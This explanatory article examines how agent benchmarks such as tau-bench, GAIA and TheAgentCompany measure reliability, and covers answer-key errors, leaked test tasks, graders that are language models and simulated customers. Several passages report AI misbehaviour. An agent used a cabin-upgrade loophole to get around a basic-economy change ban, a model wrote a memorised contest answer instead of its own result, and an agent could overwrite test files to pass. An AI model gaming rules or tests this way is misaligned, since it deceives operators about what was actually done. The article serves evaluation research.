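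Outcome consistency ranges from 0.55 to 0.87 on Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which averages results from the two benchmarks. Agents repeated the types of action they took more reliably than the order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task. Consistency also depended heavily on the kind of work. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 gives an overall consistency of 0.84 on the airline tasks and 0.61 on GAIA.

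Rabanser and colleagues found that accuracy rose steadily over two years of model releases while overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA.

### Altered tools and reworded requests

The robustness tests vary some of the conditions that pass^k holds fixed. In one test, the researchers renamed fields and reformatted the data that tools returned, without changing the information. For example, a flight record's departure time might change from "14:00:00" to "2:00 PM" and its "flight_number" field to "flightNumber", with the whole record placed inside another layer. In another, GPT-4o rewrote each instruction in five versions that imitated someone typing in a hurry, with abbreviations, small errors and missing punctuation. A third test simulated timeouts, server errors and refused connections during tool calls.

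Each robustness score is the success rate under the changed conditions divided by the normal success rate, capped at 1. A score of 0.87 means an agent succeeded 87% as often as usual. The table summarises Princeton's figures for the 15 agents, averaged over both benchmarks.

| Condition | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool faults | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Altered tools | 0.82 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
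| Reworded requests | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.96 |

Most agents handled faults and new formats well but did worse when the same request was worded differently. This is a problem for a service desk, because customers phrase requests in their own way. Performance dropped more on GAIA, where a slightly different reading of a question can lead the agent to run a different search. In the airline tasks, most rewordings still led to the same few tool calls.

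On the airline tasks, GPT-5.5 normally succeeded 79.5% of the time. According to Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, it kept its full success rate with reworded requests and 92% of it with altered tools. Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* records a normal success rate of 60.3% for GPT-5.2, which kept 87% of that rate with reworded requests and 89% with altered tools. These differences are small in absolute terms. GPT-5.5's loss with altered tools is fewer than two of 26 tasks, which chance could easily produce.

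The high scores for tool faults also come from a fairly easy test. Rabanser and colleagues triggered a fault on 20% of calls, but in their published pseudocode the software around the tool then makes up to three recovery attempts, which succeed with probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three fail about 10% of the time, so only about 2% of calls would return an error to the agent. They acknowledge that the changes they tested cover only part of what happens in real systems and leave out new versions of a tool and reorganised databases. A score near 1 shows that an agent can handle a renamed field, which is much easier than moving to a different booking system.

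### Whether an agent knows when it has failed

A business can tolerate more failures if the agent flags the doubtful cases for a person to check. After each task, the researchers asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. The agent is well calibrated if it succeeds on about 80% of the tasks where it reports 80% confidence. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher rating than a randomly chosen failure, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

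An agent can be well calibrated but poor at discrimination. If it succeeds 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence on every task, it is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings are useless for deciding which cases to check. Calibration improved clearly in recent models, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, and even on τ-bench, GPT-5.2 scored only 0.57 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.72. Rabanser and colleagues found that for most models, setting aside the low-confidence airline cases helped no more than setting aside cases at random. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 were modest exceptions.

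This weakens the case for relying on a selective agent. A company may know that the agent always fails on a certain fraction of requests, but it can't keep those requests away from the agent if neither the agent nor anyone else can recognise them when they arrive.

### Why safety stays out of the average

The study's overall reliability score is the unweighted average of consistency, predictability and robustness. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because harm may come from a few rare events that an average would hide. Their example is an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1%.

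They calculate safety as

1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations)

A minor violation has a severity of 0.25, a medium one 0.5 and a serious one 1. An agent that does something disastrous on one task in a hundred therefore gets 0.99. Averaging this figure with the other three would have raised every agent's overall score in the study.

GPT-5.5's airline results show the same problem on a smaller scale. It broke a rule on 6.4% of tasks, with an average severity of 0.6, yet its safety score is still 0.96 (1 − 0.064 × 0.6). Keeping safety separate prevents the other scores from masking it, but the formula still averages frequent small violations with rare large ones, so anyone using the score needs to look at the violations themselves. On the airline tasks, the most common violations were incorrect charges and refunds.

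GPT-4o judged which actions were violations and how serious they were. Rabanser and colleagues list this as a limitation of the study and want future versions to include measures that people have validated.

### Disputes over the choice and weighting of measures

Rabanser and colleagues fixed their list of measures before running the experiments, so that their expectation of slow progress couldn't influence the choice. They accept that the choice is still partly subjective, and the exact formulas also affect the scores. In the preprint, a mistake in the outcome consistency formula gave a task 0 unless all five runs agreed. The researchers' post from that time reports scores of 30% to 75%, while the corrected table runs from 0.55 to 0.87. The formula may not explain the whole change, because the final version also added models and closed off ways for agents to find GAIA's answers. With only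 five runs, the corrected formula gives an agent with a 50% chance of success on every task an average score of 0.2, when the intended score is 0.

The equal weights are also questionable. Consistency makes up a third of the overall score, and outcome consistency makes up a third of that. Whether an agent succeeds every time therefore counts for one-ninth of the score, the same as whether its runs cost similar amounts. Most airlines would want consistent success to count for more than consistent cost. The order of actions matters to an auditor who has to trace what the agent did, but much less to a customer, and in creative work a varied approach may be an advantage. Rabanser and colleagues respond that users can reweight the measures or leave some out.

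Dividing by the normal success rate produces some odd rankings, because an agent that fails most tasks has few successes to lose. Claude 3 Haiku succeeded on only 20.5% of airline runs, but Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives it a robustness score of 0.979, slightly above GPT-5.5's 0.973. Robustness scores are most useful for comparing agents with similar success rates.

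Predictability has the opposite weakness, because it depends heavily on accuracy. The overall score measures it using only the Brier score. An agent that reports 90% confidence on every task gets a predictability of 0.35 if it succeeds 20% of the time and 0.83 if it succeeds 80% of the time, even though its confidence is no better at distinguishing the tasks it will fail. Part of the overall improvement in reliability may therefore be an improvement in accuracy.

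These features make it hard to say how far reliability "lags". The least accurate agent in the table succeeds on 16.7% of tasks but still scores 0.69 for reliability, which leaves little room to rise. The most reliable agent scores 0.87. Between these two agents, the shortfall from a perfect score drops by more than half, from 0.31 to 0.13. Rabanser and colleagues expect each tenfold cut in unreliability to be about as hard as the one before, which is a reason to measure progress by how much unreliability remains. The individual results are better supported than the overall trend, particularly the inconsistent outcomes on GAIA and the weak discrimination.

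Rabanser and colleagues agree that an agent with 100% accuracy would also be perfectly consistent, but they point out that agents are not close to that on realistic tasks. This is their reply to a more basic objection, that reliability will take care of itself as accuracy approaches 100%. Results for GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 support the reply, because the two models had nearly equal accuracy but very different consistency.

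Other researchers would change the list. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) would add recoverability and governability for agents that act on outside systems or keep a memory. It would also score an agent's confidence against both its final answer and the soundness of its steps. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) adopts most of the Princeton measures but rejects a combined score. It recommends setting a minimum for each measure before testing, so that perfect handling of server errors can't offset giving two customers different answers to the same question.

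## Whether a pass means the task was done

Measures such as pass^k are based on how often the grader marks a run as successful. If the grader is wrong about a task, running the agent on it twenty more times repeats the error.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sets out two conditions for trusting a score. Task validity means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability the designers want to test. Outcome validity means that the grader reports success if and only if the agent did the task.

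WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on simulated websites, lacked task validity in places. Some of its sites limited how many requests a visitor could make, so an agent that knew what to do could still fail. SWE-bench Verified, in which agents repair faults in real software, had a problem with outcome validity. In one task, the agent had to make a curve-fitting function work on pairs of numbers with some numbers missing. The test tried only pairs in which both numbers were missing, so an IBM agent's repair passed even though it stops with an error when just one is missing.

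### An audit of ten benchmarks

Zhu and colleagues turned the two conditions into a checklist and applied it to ten popular agent benchmarks, including τ-bench but not TheAgentCompany. Seven had flaws in outcome validity and seven in task validity.

These counts mix serious flaws with minor ones. MLE-bench, which tests machine-learning engineering, is among the seven benchmarks with task-validity flaws because its instructions omit the version numbers of tools such as Python. SWE-Lancer is in the same group because an agent could overwrite the test files and score 100% without completing any task. Flaws can also raise or lower scores. KernelBench, which tests code for graphics chips, overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points. In OSWorld, a benchmark of computer use, changes to live websites broke 13 of the 46 Chrome browser tasks and lowered one leading agent's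 score on those tasks by 28 points.

The checklist can also miss errors. τ-bench received full marks for task validity, including for correct answer keys, because its designers had described checking the keys by hand. Auditors who later went through the tasks found many wrong keys.

### The agent that does nothing

Zhu and colleagues' best-known finding is that an agent can pass 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks by returning an empty response. It works like this:

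1. The simulated customer asks for something the policy forbids, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket.
2. A good agent looks up the booking, sees that the rules rule out a refund, and refuses. The correct final database is therefore the one the agent started with.
3. The task requires no particular figure or phrase in the agent's messages, so that half of the reward is satisfied automatically.
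4. An agent that says nothing and calls no tools also leaves the database unchanged, and the grader gives it a 1.

Tasks of this kind make up 19 of the 50 airline tasks (38%) but only about seven of the 115 retail tasks (6%). An agent that printed all the data it could find would pass slightly more, 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks, because a few more tasks require only a short piece of text that is bound to appear in the output.

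The empty agent scores 38% on the airline tasks, more than the 35.2% average of the GPT-4o agent in Yao and colleagues' paper. It gets the same result on each task every time, so its pass^k is 38% for every k. Yao and colleagues' later leaderboard lists a GPT-4o agent at 42.0% on single attempts, but at only 20.0% when it had to succeed in all four attempts.

A capable agent may refuse the same requests for the right reasons and deserve those passes, so not every airline score is 38 points too high. But the grader cannot distinguish deserved passes from the empty agent's. GPT-4o's lower score also partly reflects its own mistakes. To score below 38%, it must have failed some of these 19 tasks, most likely by changing a booking it should have left alone. Being ignored is better for a customer than having a flight wrongly cancelled, but an airline needs an agent that avoids both.

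Zhu and colleagues classify the empty agent's passes inconsistently. In their introduction, they cite them as an example of poor task validity, since the agent passes without knowing any ticketing rules, but in their detailed assessment they mark τ-bench down for outcome validity. Both descriptions fit, and in either case the practical remedy is to publish the score of an agent that does nothing next to the others.

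### Wrong answers in the answer key

Cuadron, Yu and colleagues at Amazon reviewed all of τ-bench's airline and retail tasks by hand in *SABER* (2025). They estimated that faults in the benchmark limited scores to about 70% on the airline tasks and 92% on the retail tasks, so an agent that made no mistakes would still have failed about 15 airline tasks and nine retail ones.

In one retail task, the answer key required exchanging an item for an identical one, although the shop's policy requires a different version. In an airline task, the key required giving a customer a $150 certificate for a delayed flight. The policy allows this only if the customer changes or cancels the booking, and this customer wanted to do neither. The audit also found that 31 of the 50 airline tasks and 53 of the 115 retail tasks gave the simulated customer too little detail. For example, a customer might offer to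 pay with "the credit card" when there were two on file and the grader accepted only one.

Some keys had the opposite fault to the $150 certificate. Cuadron and colleagues report that the original keys for four airline tasks left the bookings unchanged when the agent should have cancelled a reservation, moved a flight or booked a new one. An agent that did nothing could therefore pass these tasks, while one that made the correct change could fail.

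Some of the corrections don't fix a wrong grade. Several of the retail changes accept two transactions in either order, and one deletes an unnecessary calculation from the answer key. τ-bench compares only the final databases, so these changes should rarely affect a score. Other corrections are debatable. In one, the agent must now cancel a booking because the customer says someone approved it by phone. Many airlines would not want that rule, since any customer could make the same claim.

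Sierra used this audit when it prepared τ³-bench, released in March 2026. Its repository lists at least 75 task fixes in the airline, retail and banking domains. The fixes remove incorrect actions from the answer keys, clarify ambiguous instructions and correct impossible requirements. Sierra credits outside contributors, including Anthropic. Its announcement gives no scores from before and after the fixes.

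Princeton's researchers dropped the faulty airline tasks instead of repairing them. According to Princeton HAL, some of the excluded tasks had wrong passenger details, and others had dates that had already passed, which made the requested change impossible. The highest score on the site is 58.8% for all 50 tasks and 83.1% for the 26 that remain. Dropping a task avoids having to decide its right answer, but it makes the score less precise. With one attempt per task, a score of 83% has a 95% margin of error of about 14 points on 26 tasks, compared with about 10 on 50.

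### How far the scores moved

Two groups of researchers each ran the same models on the original airline tasks and on corrected versions. Cuadron and colleagues used τ-bench and averaged three runs. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, a technical report published with the model in 2025, gives averages over five runs of τ²-bench with Anthropic's own corrections.

| Model | Original airline tasks | Corrected airline tasks | Change | Corrections by |
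|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% | +33.6 | Cuadron and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% | +20.8 | Cuadron and colleagues |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 49.3% | 58.5% | +9.2 | Cuadron and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.1% | 87.8% | +17.7 | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 63.0% | 77.9% | +14.9 | Anthropic |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.0% | 77.4% | +7.4 | Anthropic |

Faulty tasks can change a ranking because they don't lower every agent's score by the same amount. Among the three models Cuadron and colleagues tested, GPT-5 ranked last on the original tasks and first on the corrected ones. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 tied on the original tasks but were ten points apart after the corrections. An agent that follows the written policy closely may disagree with a wrong answer key more often than a careless agent does, which would explain why some strong models gained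 most. In retail, where fewer keys were wrong, the same three models gained 2.6 to 9 points.

The corrected scores also call for some caution. Both sets of corrections changed more than the answer keys, and clearer instructions for the simulated customer can make a task easier as well as fairer. Anthropic was also correcting a test of its own models, and it added advice to the agent's prompt about the models' known mistakes. Two companies working on different models both found large gains, so the direction of the change is well supported, but its exact size is less certain.

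Faulty tasks can also distort how much a better scaffold appears to help. Cuadron and colleagues tested a safeguard called SABER, which makes the agent confirm each change to the records with the customer and reminds it of the relevant rules. The safeguard raised GPT-5's score by 17.3 points on the original airline tasks but by only 3.1 on the corrected ones. The researchers conclude that the gains are consistently larger on the corrected benchmark, which is true of Qwen3-Thinking but not of GPT-5.

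### Test tasks inside the agent's instructions

Even when the answer keys are correct, an agent can pass because it has seen the answers. Princeton HAL's *TAU-bench Airline* page records a case from December 2025. One scaffold on the leaderboard, a "few-shot" agent, had worked examples in its prompt for the model to imitate, and the file of examples included tasks from the test itself. Princeton removed all of that scaffold's results and kept those of a simpler agent that receives no examples.

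The leak was in the scaffold, so replacing the model would not have fixed it, and a grader that checks only the final database could not have detected it. The agent may have booked the right flight in every run that passed, but those passes are little evidence of how it would handle a customer whose request is not in the file.

Answers can also reach a model through its training data, where they are harder to find. Anthropic filtered its training data for benchmark questions and still found some from AIME, an American mathematics competition. In one transcript, Claude Opus 4.5 reached the fraction 27903/32768 and had to add its numerator and denominator. The sum is 60,671, but the model wrote the official answer, 237. A grader that checks only the last line would mark this as correct.

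### A flight change the answer key did not allow

In the hardest cases, people who have read the rules disagree about what the agent should have done. Anthropic's November 2025 launch post, *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, describes one such case from τ²-bench. A distressed customer with a basic-economy ticket wants to fly two days later. The airline does not allow changes to basic-economy flights, so the answer key requires the agent to refuse.

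Claude Opus 4.5 found another way. The policy also contains the sentence "all reservations, including basic economy, can change cabin without changing the flights". The agent reasoned that the ban applies only to basic economy, so it could first move the customer to a higher cabin, with him paying the difference, and then change the flights. The grader scored this as a failure.

Anthropic's launch post calls the solution insightful and legitimate, while its system card describes it as a loophole that leads to an outcome the policy was designed to prevent. The system card also reports a second route, in which the agent cancelled the booking and made a new one, reasoning that this was not a modification.

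The agent has a strong case under the rules as written. They permit each step, and the sentence about cabins names basic economy, so the permission is hardly an oversight. Similar reasoning is correct in τ-bench's Mia Li task, where the agent should respond to a forbidden change by cancelling the ticket within 24 hours and booking another. One task in Cuadron and colleagues' corrected version even has the agent upgrade a basic-economy ticket before changing the flight, and cites this as the airline's policy.

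The airline probably doesn't want customers to wait until their plans change before paying for a changeable ticket. Suppose a basic-economy ticket costs $100 and a changeable one costs $150. If customers can pay the extra $50 after their plans change, few will pay it in advance, and the airline will lose most of what it earns from selling flexibility. But an airline might be happy to collect $50 from a customer who would otherwise leave an empty seat and a bad review. The policy does not state which matters more to the airline.

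A customer who upgrades and stays in the higher cabin has bought a ticket that allows changes, and the airline has been paid for it. This is a fair reading of the rules, and the failing grade for it was a mistake. Anthropic also observed that the agent could move the customer back to basic economy afterwards. That is much harder to defend, because the customer would then hold a basic-economy ticket with different flights, which is what the ban forbids.

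A careful employee who noticed the gap might have asked a supervisor before using it. τ-bench gives the agent a tool for transferring customers to a human, and a transfer would have left the bookings unchanged and earned a pass. An agent that never noticed the sentence about cabins and simply refused the request would also have passed. We can therefore learn very little from the grade about how well each agent understood the policy.

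An employer might worry more about the agent's apparent reason for looking. Anthropic reports that empathy seemed to drive the behaviour, and that in one case the model described the customer's situation as heartbreaking in its written reasoning. If an agent searches for exceptions mainly when the story is sad, customers with the same ticket will get different treatment, and some will learn to tell sad stories. Anthropic acknowledges that in other settings, finding clever ways around an intended limit could count as gaming the rules.

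The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic rewrote the policy to forbid modifications by any route. This suggests that the model could follow the stricter rule and that the original wording was the problem. Anthropic advises against using the airline tasks to compare models or to measure how well they follow policy. The lesson for a business is to state the result it wants to prevent as well as the action it forbids.

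### When a language model gives the marks

τ-bench avoids judgement by allowing only one correct database. TheAgentCompany includes work such as written reports, for which no such check exists, and a language model helps grade 51 of its 175 tasks. Xu and colleagues defend this on several grounds. They say that the model mostly handles simple extraction and classification, which earlier research found language models do precisely. Three to five people reviewed and tested the graders, a keyword search usually comes first, and the scoring system can restore credit for sound work. They conclude that the main concerns about using a model as a judge "should be dismissed".

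The defence is reasonable for checks such as whether a message mentions the right three drinks, but weaker for other tasks in the same benchmark. Xu and colleagues say they used a language model to assess complex, unstructured work that a fixed program could not easily assess. In the RisingWave task, for example, the model judges whether a report is clear and complete and whether the agent took account of the manager's comments. Two human managers might disagree about these judgements.

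Restoring credit also corrects only the cases where the judge marked good work too low, not those where it accepted bad work. Xu and colleagues don't compare the model's marks with human marks for the same work, so the rate of either error is unknown. The judge was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which also powered the best agent in the 2024 results. There is no evidence that it favoured its own work, but a human check would have tested for this.

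Other benchmarks show how grading can go wrong. Zhu and colleagues found that WebArena's language-model judge accepted an empty reply as the correct answer to questions marked "N/A". Anthropic reworded the grading instructions for BrowseComp-Plus, a test of searching a fixed collection of documents, because the old wording had led the judge to reject correct answers. Regrading GPT-5's existing transcripts with the new instructions raised its score from 70.12% to 72.89%.

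If the judge in TheAgentCompany was similarly wrong on one in ten of the 51 tasks, and always in the same direction, the number of completed tasks would change by about five, and the completion rate by about three percentage points. That could not explain the gap of more than 12 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, but it could account for a good part of the eight-task gain from OpenHands-Versa.

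### The right result by the wrong procedure

An agent can also reach the correct final state in a way its employer would not accept, as Cao and colleagues found in many passing τ-bench runs. Some of the rules broken in these runs exist to protect the customer from mistakes that the agent happened not to make. For example, an agent that doesn't ask the customer to confirm an action can still reach the correct final state if it has understood the customer correctly.

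Experiments by Cuadron and colleagues suggest that this rule also affects results. When they made Qwen3-Thinking get confirmation before every change to the records, without the reminders about the rules, its score on the corrected tasks rose from 58.0% to 68.7% in the airline domain and from 66.9% to 80.5% in retail. The simulated customer can compare each proposed change with its written instructions, so it may catch more mistakes than a real customer would. Still, confirmation appears to prevent many failures, and the reward gives no direct credit for it.

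The same paper measured which departures from the answer key are associated with failure. Each extra or missing action that changes the records cut the odds of success by between 55% and 96%, depending on the model and domain, while an extra or missing look-up cut them by at most 19%. Cuadron and colleagues take this as evidence that a few actions decide whether an agent succeeds. But the result follows partly from the grading, because a reward based on the final database depends on little besides changes to the records. An agent that looked through another customer's records for no reason would not lose any reward for it.

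τ-bench does at least compare the whole database, so it catches unwanted changes that a narrower check would miss. OSWorld's graders examine only the parts of the computer relevant to the task, and Zhu and colleagues point out that an agent could do additional damage elsewhere without losing credit.

Some newer tests grade an agent's actions as well as the result. An unrelated benchmark for programming agents, also called *SABER* (2026), examines the record of an agent's actions and the state in which it leaves a software project. Agents are expected to choose operations that use no more access than the job needs and to preserve the rest of the project. *SABER* concludes that refusing dangerous requests is not enough, because an agent can also do harm while carrying out a legitimate one. Blocking unsafe actions during a run can also reduce task success. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Srivastava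 and colleagues, 2026) describes this trade-off on τ-bench and reports that it depends on how long the task is.

Grading the procedure an agent follows again raises the difficulty of deciding which steps matter. An agent can look up two bookings in either order, but it must check a caller's identity even if the caller turns out to be honest. An organisation can list the few steps an agent must never skip and have a program look for them in the transcript. This is easier than checking whether the agent followed the policy in general, and it leaves the agent free to do the rest in its own way.

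### What repairing a benchmark changes

These faults are now known, and researchers have corrected many of them. The corrected airline tasks are a better test than the original ones, but the repairs were slow. τ-bench came out in June 2024, and τ²-bench kept the faulty airline and retail tasks a year later. Anthropic and Cuadron's team published corrected scores in late 2025, and Sierra's general release of corrections followed in March 2026.

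Repairs also tend to catch undeserved failures before undeserved passes. When a strong agent fails a task, its developers have a reason to read the transcript and dispute the answer key. Nobody has the same reason to investigate an undeserved pass. Correcting a key also doesn't prevent an agent from passing by doing nothing. When Cuadron and colleagues removed the $150 certificate from a key, the correct final database became identical to the starting one, so this became another task that an agent could pass by doing nothing.

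Correcting the tasks also makes new scores hard to compare with earlier ones. GPT-5 scored both 45.3% and 78.9% on tasks with the same name, so a newer model's 75% on the corrected tasks would look much better than the first score but worse than the second. An "airline score" may now refer to the original 50 tasks, one of several corrected sets, or Princeton's 26.

Researchers can sometimes recover the comparison by grading old transcripts with the new answer key, as Anthropic did for GPT-5 on BrowseComp-Plus. This doesn't work when the customer's instructions have changed, because the conversation might have gone differently. The older agent then has to attempt the new tasks, which costs money and is impossible once its developer has withdrawn the model. Running at least one familiar model on both versions, as both Anthropic and Cuadron et al. did, gives readers some idea of how much the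 changes affect scores. But readers can't use that difference to convert other models' scores, since the six models in the table gained anywhere from 7 to 34 points.

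## Whether simulated people stand in for real ones

Every τ-bench score depends on a second language model, which plays the customer. A good agent can fail because the simulated customer asks for the wrong thing, even when the answer key is correct, and a poor agent can pass because the customer is too helpful. The simulated customer can break its instructions, for example by asking to cancel a booking that the instructions say to keep. It can also follow them exactly and still behave unlike any real customer. Researchers can find departures from the instructions by reading transcripts, but to check whether the behavior is realistic they need to compare it with that of real people.

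### Simulated users that break their instructions

In τ²-bench, Barres and colleagues gave the simulated customer a mock phone to operate. Two annotators read each conversation and looked for places where the customer departed from its instructions, misused the phone's tools or replied unnaturally. They called an error critical if it made the task impossible to complete. gpt-4.1 played both the agent and the customer.

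| Domain | Conversations read | Any user error | Critical user error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 100 | 47% | 13% |
| Retail | 50 | 40% | 12% |
| Telecom | 50 | 16% | 6% |

A critical error by the simulated customer counts against the agent. If 13% of airline conversations contain one, an agent that makes no mistakes will score about 87%. The effect on pass^4 depends on how the errors are distributed. If they always occur in the same tasks, the perfect agent's pass^4 is also 87%, but if they occur at random across all tasks, it drops to 0.87⁴, or about 57%. Some of the inconsistency that pass^k measures may therefore come from the simulated customer rather than the agent.

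Barres and colleagues attribute telecom's lower error rate to the phone, which limits what the user can do. The drop in total errors is large enough to take seriously, but there were only six critical errors in retail and three in telecom.

*UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) later reached a different ranking. It kept GPT-5.5 as the agent on 375 tasks from the τ-bench family and had seven models take turns as the customer. For each task, Claude Opus 4.8 turned the customer's instructions into a checklist and marked the conversations against it. Averaged over the seven models, the simulated customers met every item in 78% to 82% of airline, retail and banking conversations, but in only 55% of telecom ones.

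The most common fault was giving information too early. The instructions tell the simulated user to wait until the agent asks, but in one telecom call it opened with its full name and phone number, so the agent didn't have to find out who was calling, which is part of its job. This fault lowered the pass rate by only 4 points on average, whereas abandoning the assigned goal lowered it by 52. In successful conversations, the agent made about one fewer tool call when the user volunteered information.

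In 24.4% of the successful conversations, the simulated customer broke its instructions in some way. In one, it said it was turning off airplane mode but never called the tool, and the phone stayed in airplane mode. GPT-5.5's average success rate also ranged from 64.4% to 79.6% depending on which model played the customer.

The same model wrote and applied the checklists, and only one person audited a sample of its work. Jain and Sandhu also compared the telecom users' tool calls with the required ones. They found 54 conversations in which the user skipped a necessary action, and 23 of those had passed the checklist. Their count of faulty conversations is therefore probably too low, at least for skipped actions.

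Simulated colleagues appear to make fewer serious mistakes. Xu et al. checked the simulated co-workers in TheAgentCompany across 41 tasks and found one faulty run. If they examined one run per task, the true rate of faulty runs could still be as high as about 11%. *CoworkerBench* (2026), a newer benchmark set in a simulated organisation, reports that in 23 of 798 runs (2.9%), a colleague broke its rules in a way that could affect the grading. It also tested three different models in the colleagues' roles, and no agent's success rate changed significantly.

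An unscripted reply can be realistic. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) describes a run of TheAgentCompany in which the agent asked Sarah Johnson, the simulated chief technology officer, to approve taking some code repositories offline for an inspection. She asked how long they would be unavailable, an unscripted question that a real executive might well ask. None of these checks compared simulated colleagues with real ones, who may reply days late or not at all.

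### Putting 451 people in the customer's place

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced τ-bench's simulated customer with people. They recruited 451 US residents aged 18 to 80 through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person read a task's instructions, played the customer in a chat window and filled in a survey about the agent. Three separate groups each covered all 165 retail and airline tasks, which gave 495 conversations. The researchers also ran the tasks with 31 language models as the customer. The agent was always GPT-5.2, and τ-bench's usual program graded every conversation.

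The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It scored higher when most general-purpose models played the customer, up to 77.8%. Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulated customers create an "easy mode" for the agents being tested.

The transcripts suggest why. The table compares the people's messages with those of GPT-4o, one of the simulators.

| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
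|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Contain "please", "thanks", "sorry" or similar | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Propose a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

In one retail task, the customer wanted to return an air purifier. The person playing the customer typed only a name and postcode, had to try again when the login failed, and said "I am not sure" when the agent asked which order it was. The conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences, volunteered that it did not remember the order number, and finished in three turns.

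People and simulators also reacted differently to mistakes. In an airline task, the agent pulled up the wrong booking, and the person playing the customer wrote "Wrong reservation" and repeated it. When GPT-4o played the same customer, the agent said that a booking did not match the trip GPT-4o had described. GPT-4o apologised, asked for help finding the right booking, and told the agent to add three bags to the mismatched one anyway. An agent that has only dealt with simulated customers like this has had little practice recovering from an error with an annoyed customer.

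### The User-Sim Index

Zhou and colleagues combined these comparisons in a single number, the User-Sim Index, which runs from 0 to 100:

USI = (D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100 × (1 − ECE) + Eval) / 6

The first four terms compare how simulated and real customers behave. D1 covers style, D2 how much information they give and when, D3 their questions and expressions of doubt, and D4 signs of frustration or a change of approach. Each is an average over several measurements. If people have the value H on one of these and the simulator has M, the score is

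100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

GPT-4o's score for politeness is 100 × 2 × 15.3 / (15.3 + 49.0), or about 48. A simulator would score 100 if it were polite exactly as often as people are.

ECE, the expected calibration error, measures results rather than behaviour. The researchers sorted the tasks into five levels of difficulty, calculated the difference between the agent's success rate with people and its success rate with the simulator at each level, and averaged the differences. Eval measures how closely the simulator's answers to the survey match people's.

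The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while the groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another in the same way. Stronger models were not reliably better at playing customers. Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2, below the older and smaller Gemini 2.0 Flash at 74.7.

The index is a poor guide to which simulators will accurately predict how often an agent succeeds. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's overall score was 60.3, but its calibration error was 8.1 points, the same as the error between one group of people and another. DeepSeek-V3.1, which had the highest overall score, had an error of 11.9. A simulator can therefore sound unlike a person and still give about the right success rate, perhaps because its departures from human behaviour cancel out. If so, the same errors may not cancel out for a different agent.

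The formula can also exaggerate small differences in rare behaviour. If people express certainty in 1% of messages and a simulator does so in 2%, the simulator scores only 67 on that measurement. And because the formula compares averages, a simulator could score well by making every customer moderately terse, even though some real customers write paragraphs and others write one word.

Telling the simulator to behave more like a person did not solve the problem. On 50 tasks, the researchers asked GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration after errors. The share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human rate of 11%, but expressions of uncertainty rose to twice the human rate and signs of emotion became rarer. GPT-5-mini's index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

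Another approach is to train the simulated user on real conversations. The review *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes user models trained this way that substantially lowered AI assistants' measured performance. But an incompetent simulator can also lower scores, just as a realistic one can. Zhou and colleagues tested four specialised models and found that agents did worse with all of them than with people. One of them, UserLM-8B, sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as the customer-service agent.

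### When the customer is content and the grader is not

The survey asked each participant whether the agent had completed the task. Their answers were only weakly related to τ-bench's reward. Participants judged the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations τ-bench marked as failed, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it marked as passed.

If an agent refunds a non-refundable ticket at a customer's request, the customer is delighted but the airline loses the fare. τ-bench scores this 0, which is right for an airline that wants its rules followed. Customers also cannot see the database. If an agent says it has changed an address but never calls the tool, the customer will leave satisfied and the parcel will go to the old house. The participants had no real parcels coming and rated the agent as soon as the chat ended, so their ratings could not reflect a failed delivery.

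In other cases the customer is the better judge, because the answer key is wrong or too narrow. A participant who chose a credit card that the grader does not accept still got what they asked for. Zhou and colleagues used the original tasks and argue that any faults affect people and simulators alike. This supports the comparison between 63.6% and 77.8%, but not the 70.6%, because a grader with a wrong key fails conversations that a sensible customer would call successful.

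Some of the disagreement in the other direction comes from different meanings of "success". One survey answer was that the agent had not completed the task because of a policy, and had clearly explained this. Of the conversations people described this way, 81% had earned a reward of 1. The survey answer and the reward are consistent in these cases, because the agent did its job without giving the customer what they wanted.

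A business needs to know both whether the agent followed its rules and whether customers got help. When the grader and the customer disagree over a rule and the answer key is correct, the grader's result should determine whether the agent complied. The customer's view is still evidence of how the rule affects customers. If hundreds of them leave angry after a correct refusal, the problem may be the policy rather than the agent.

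A simulated customer's survey answers are not a substitute for real people's. GPT-5.1 filled in the same survey as people did and rated the agent 1.11 points more human-like, on a scale only two points wide. It also indicated much greater willingness to use the agent again.

### Which people the simulator resembles

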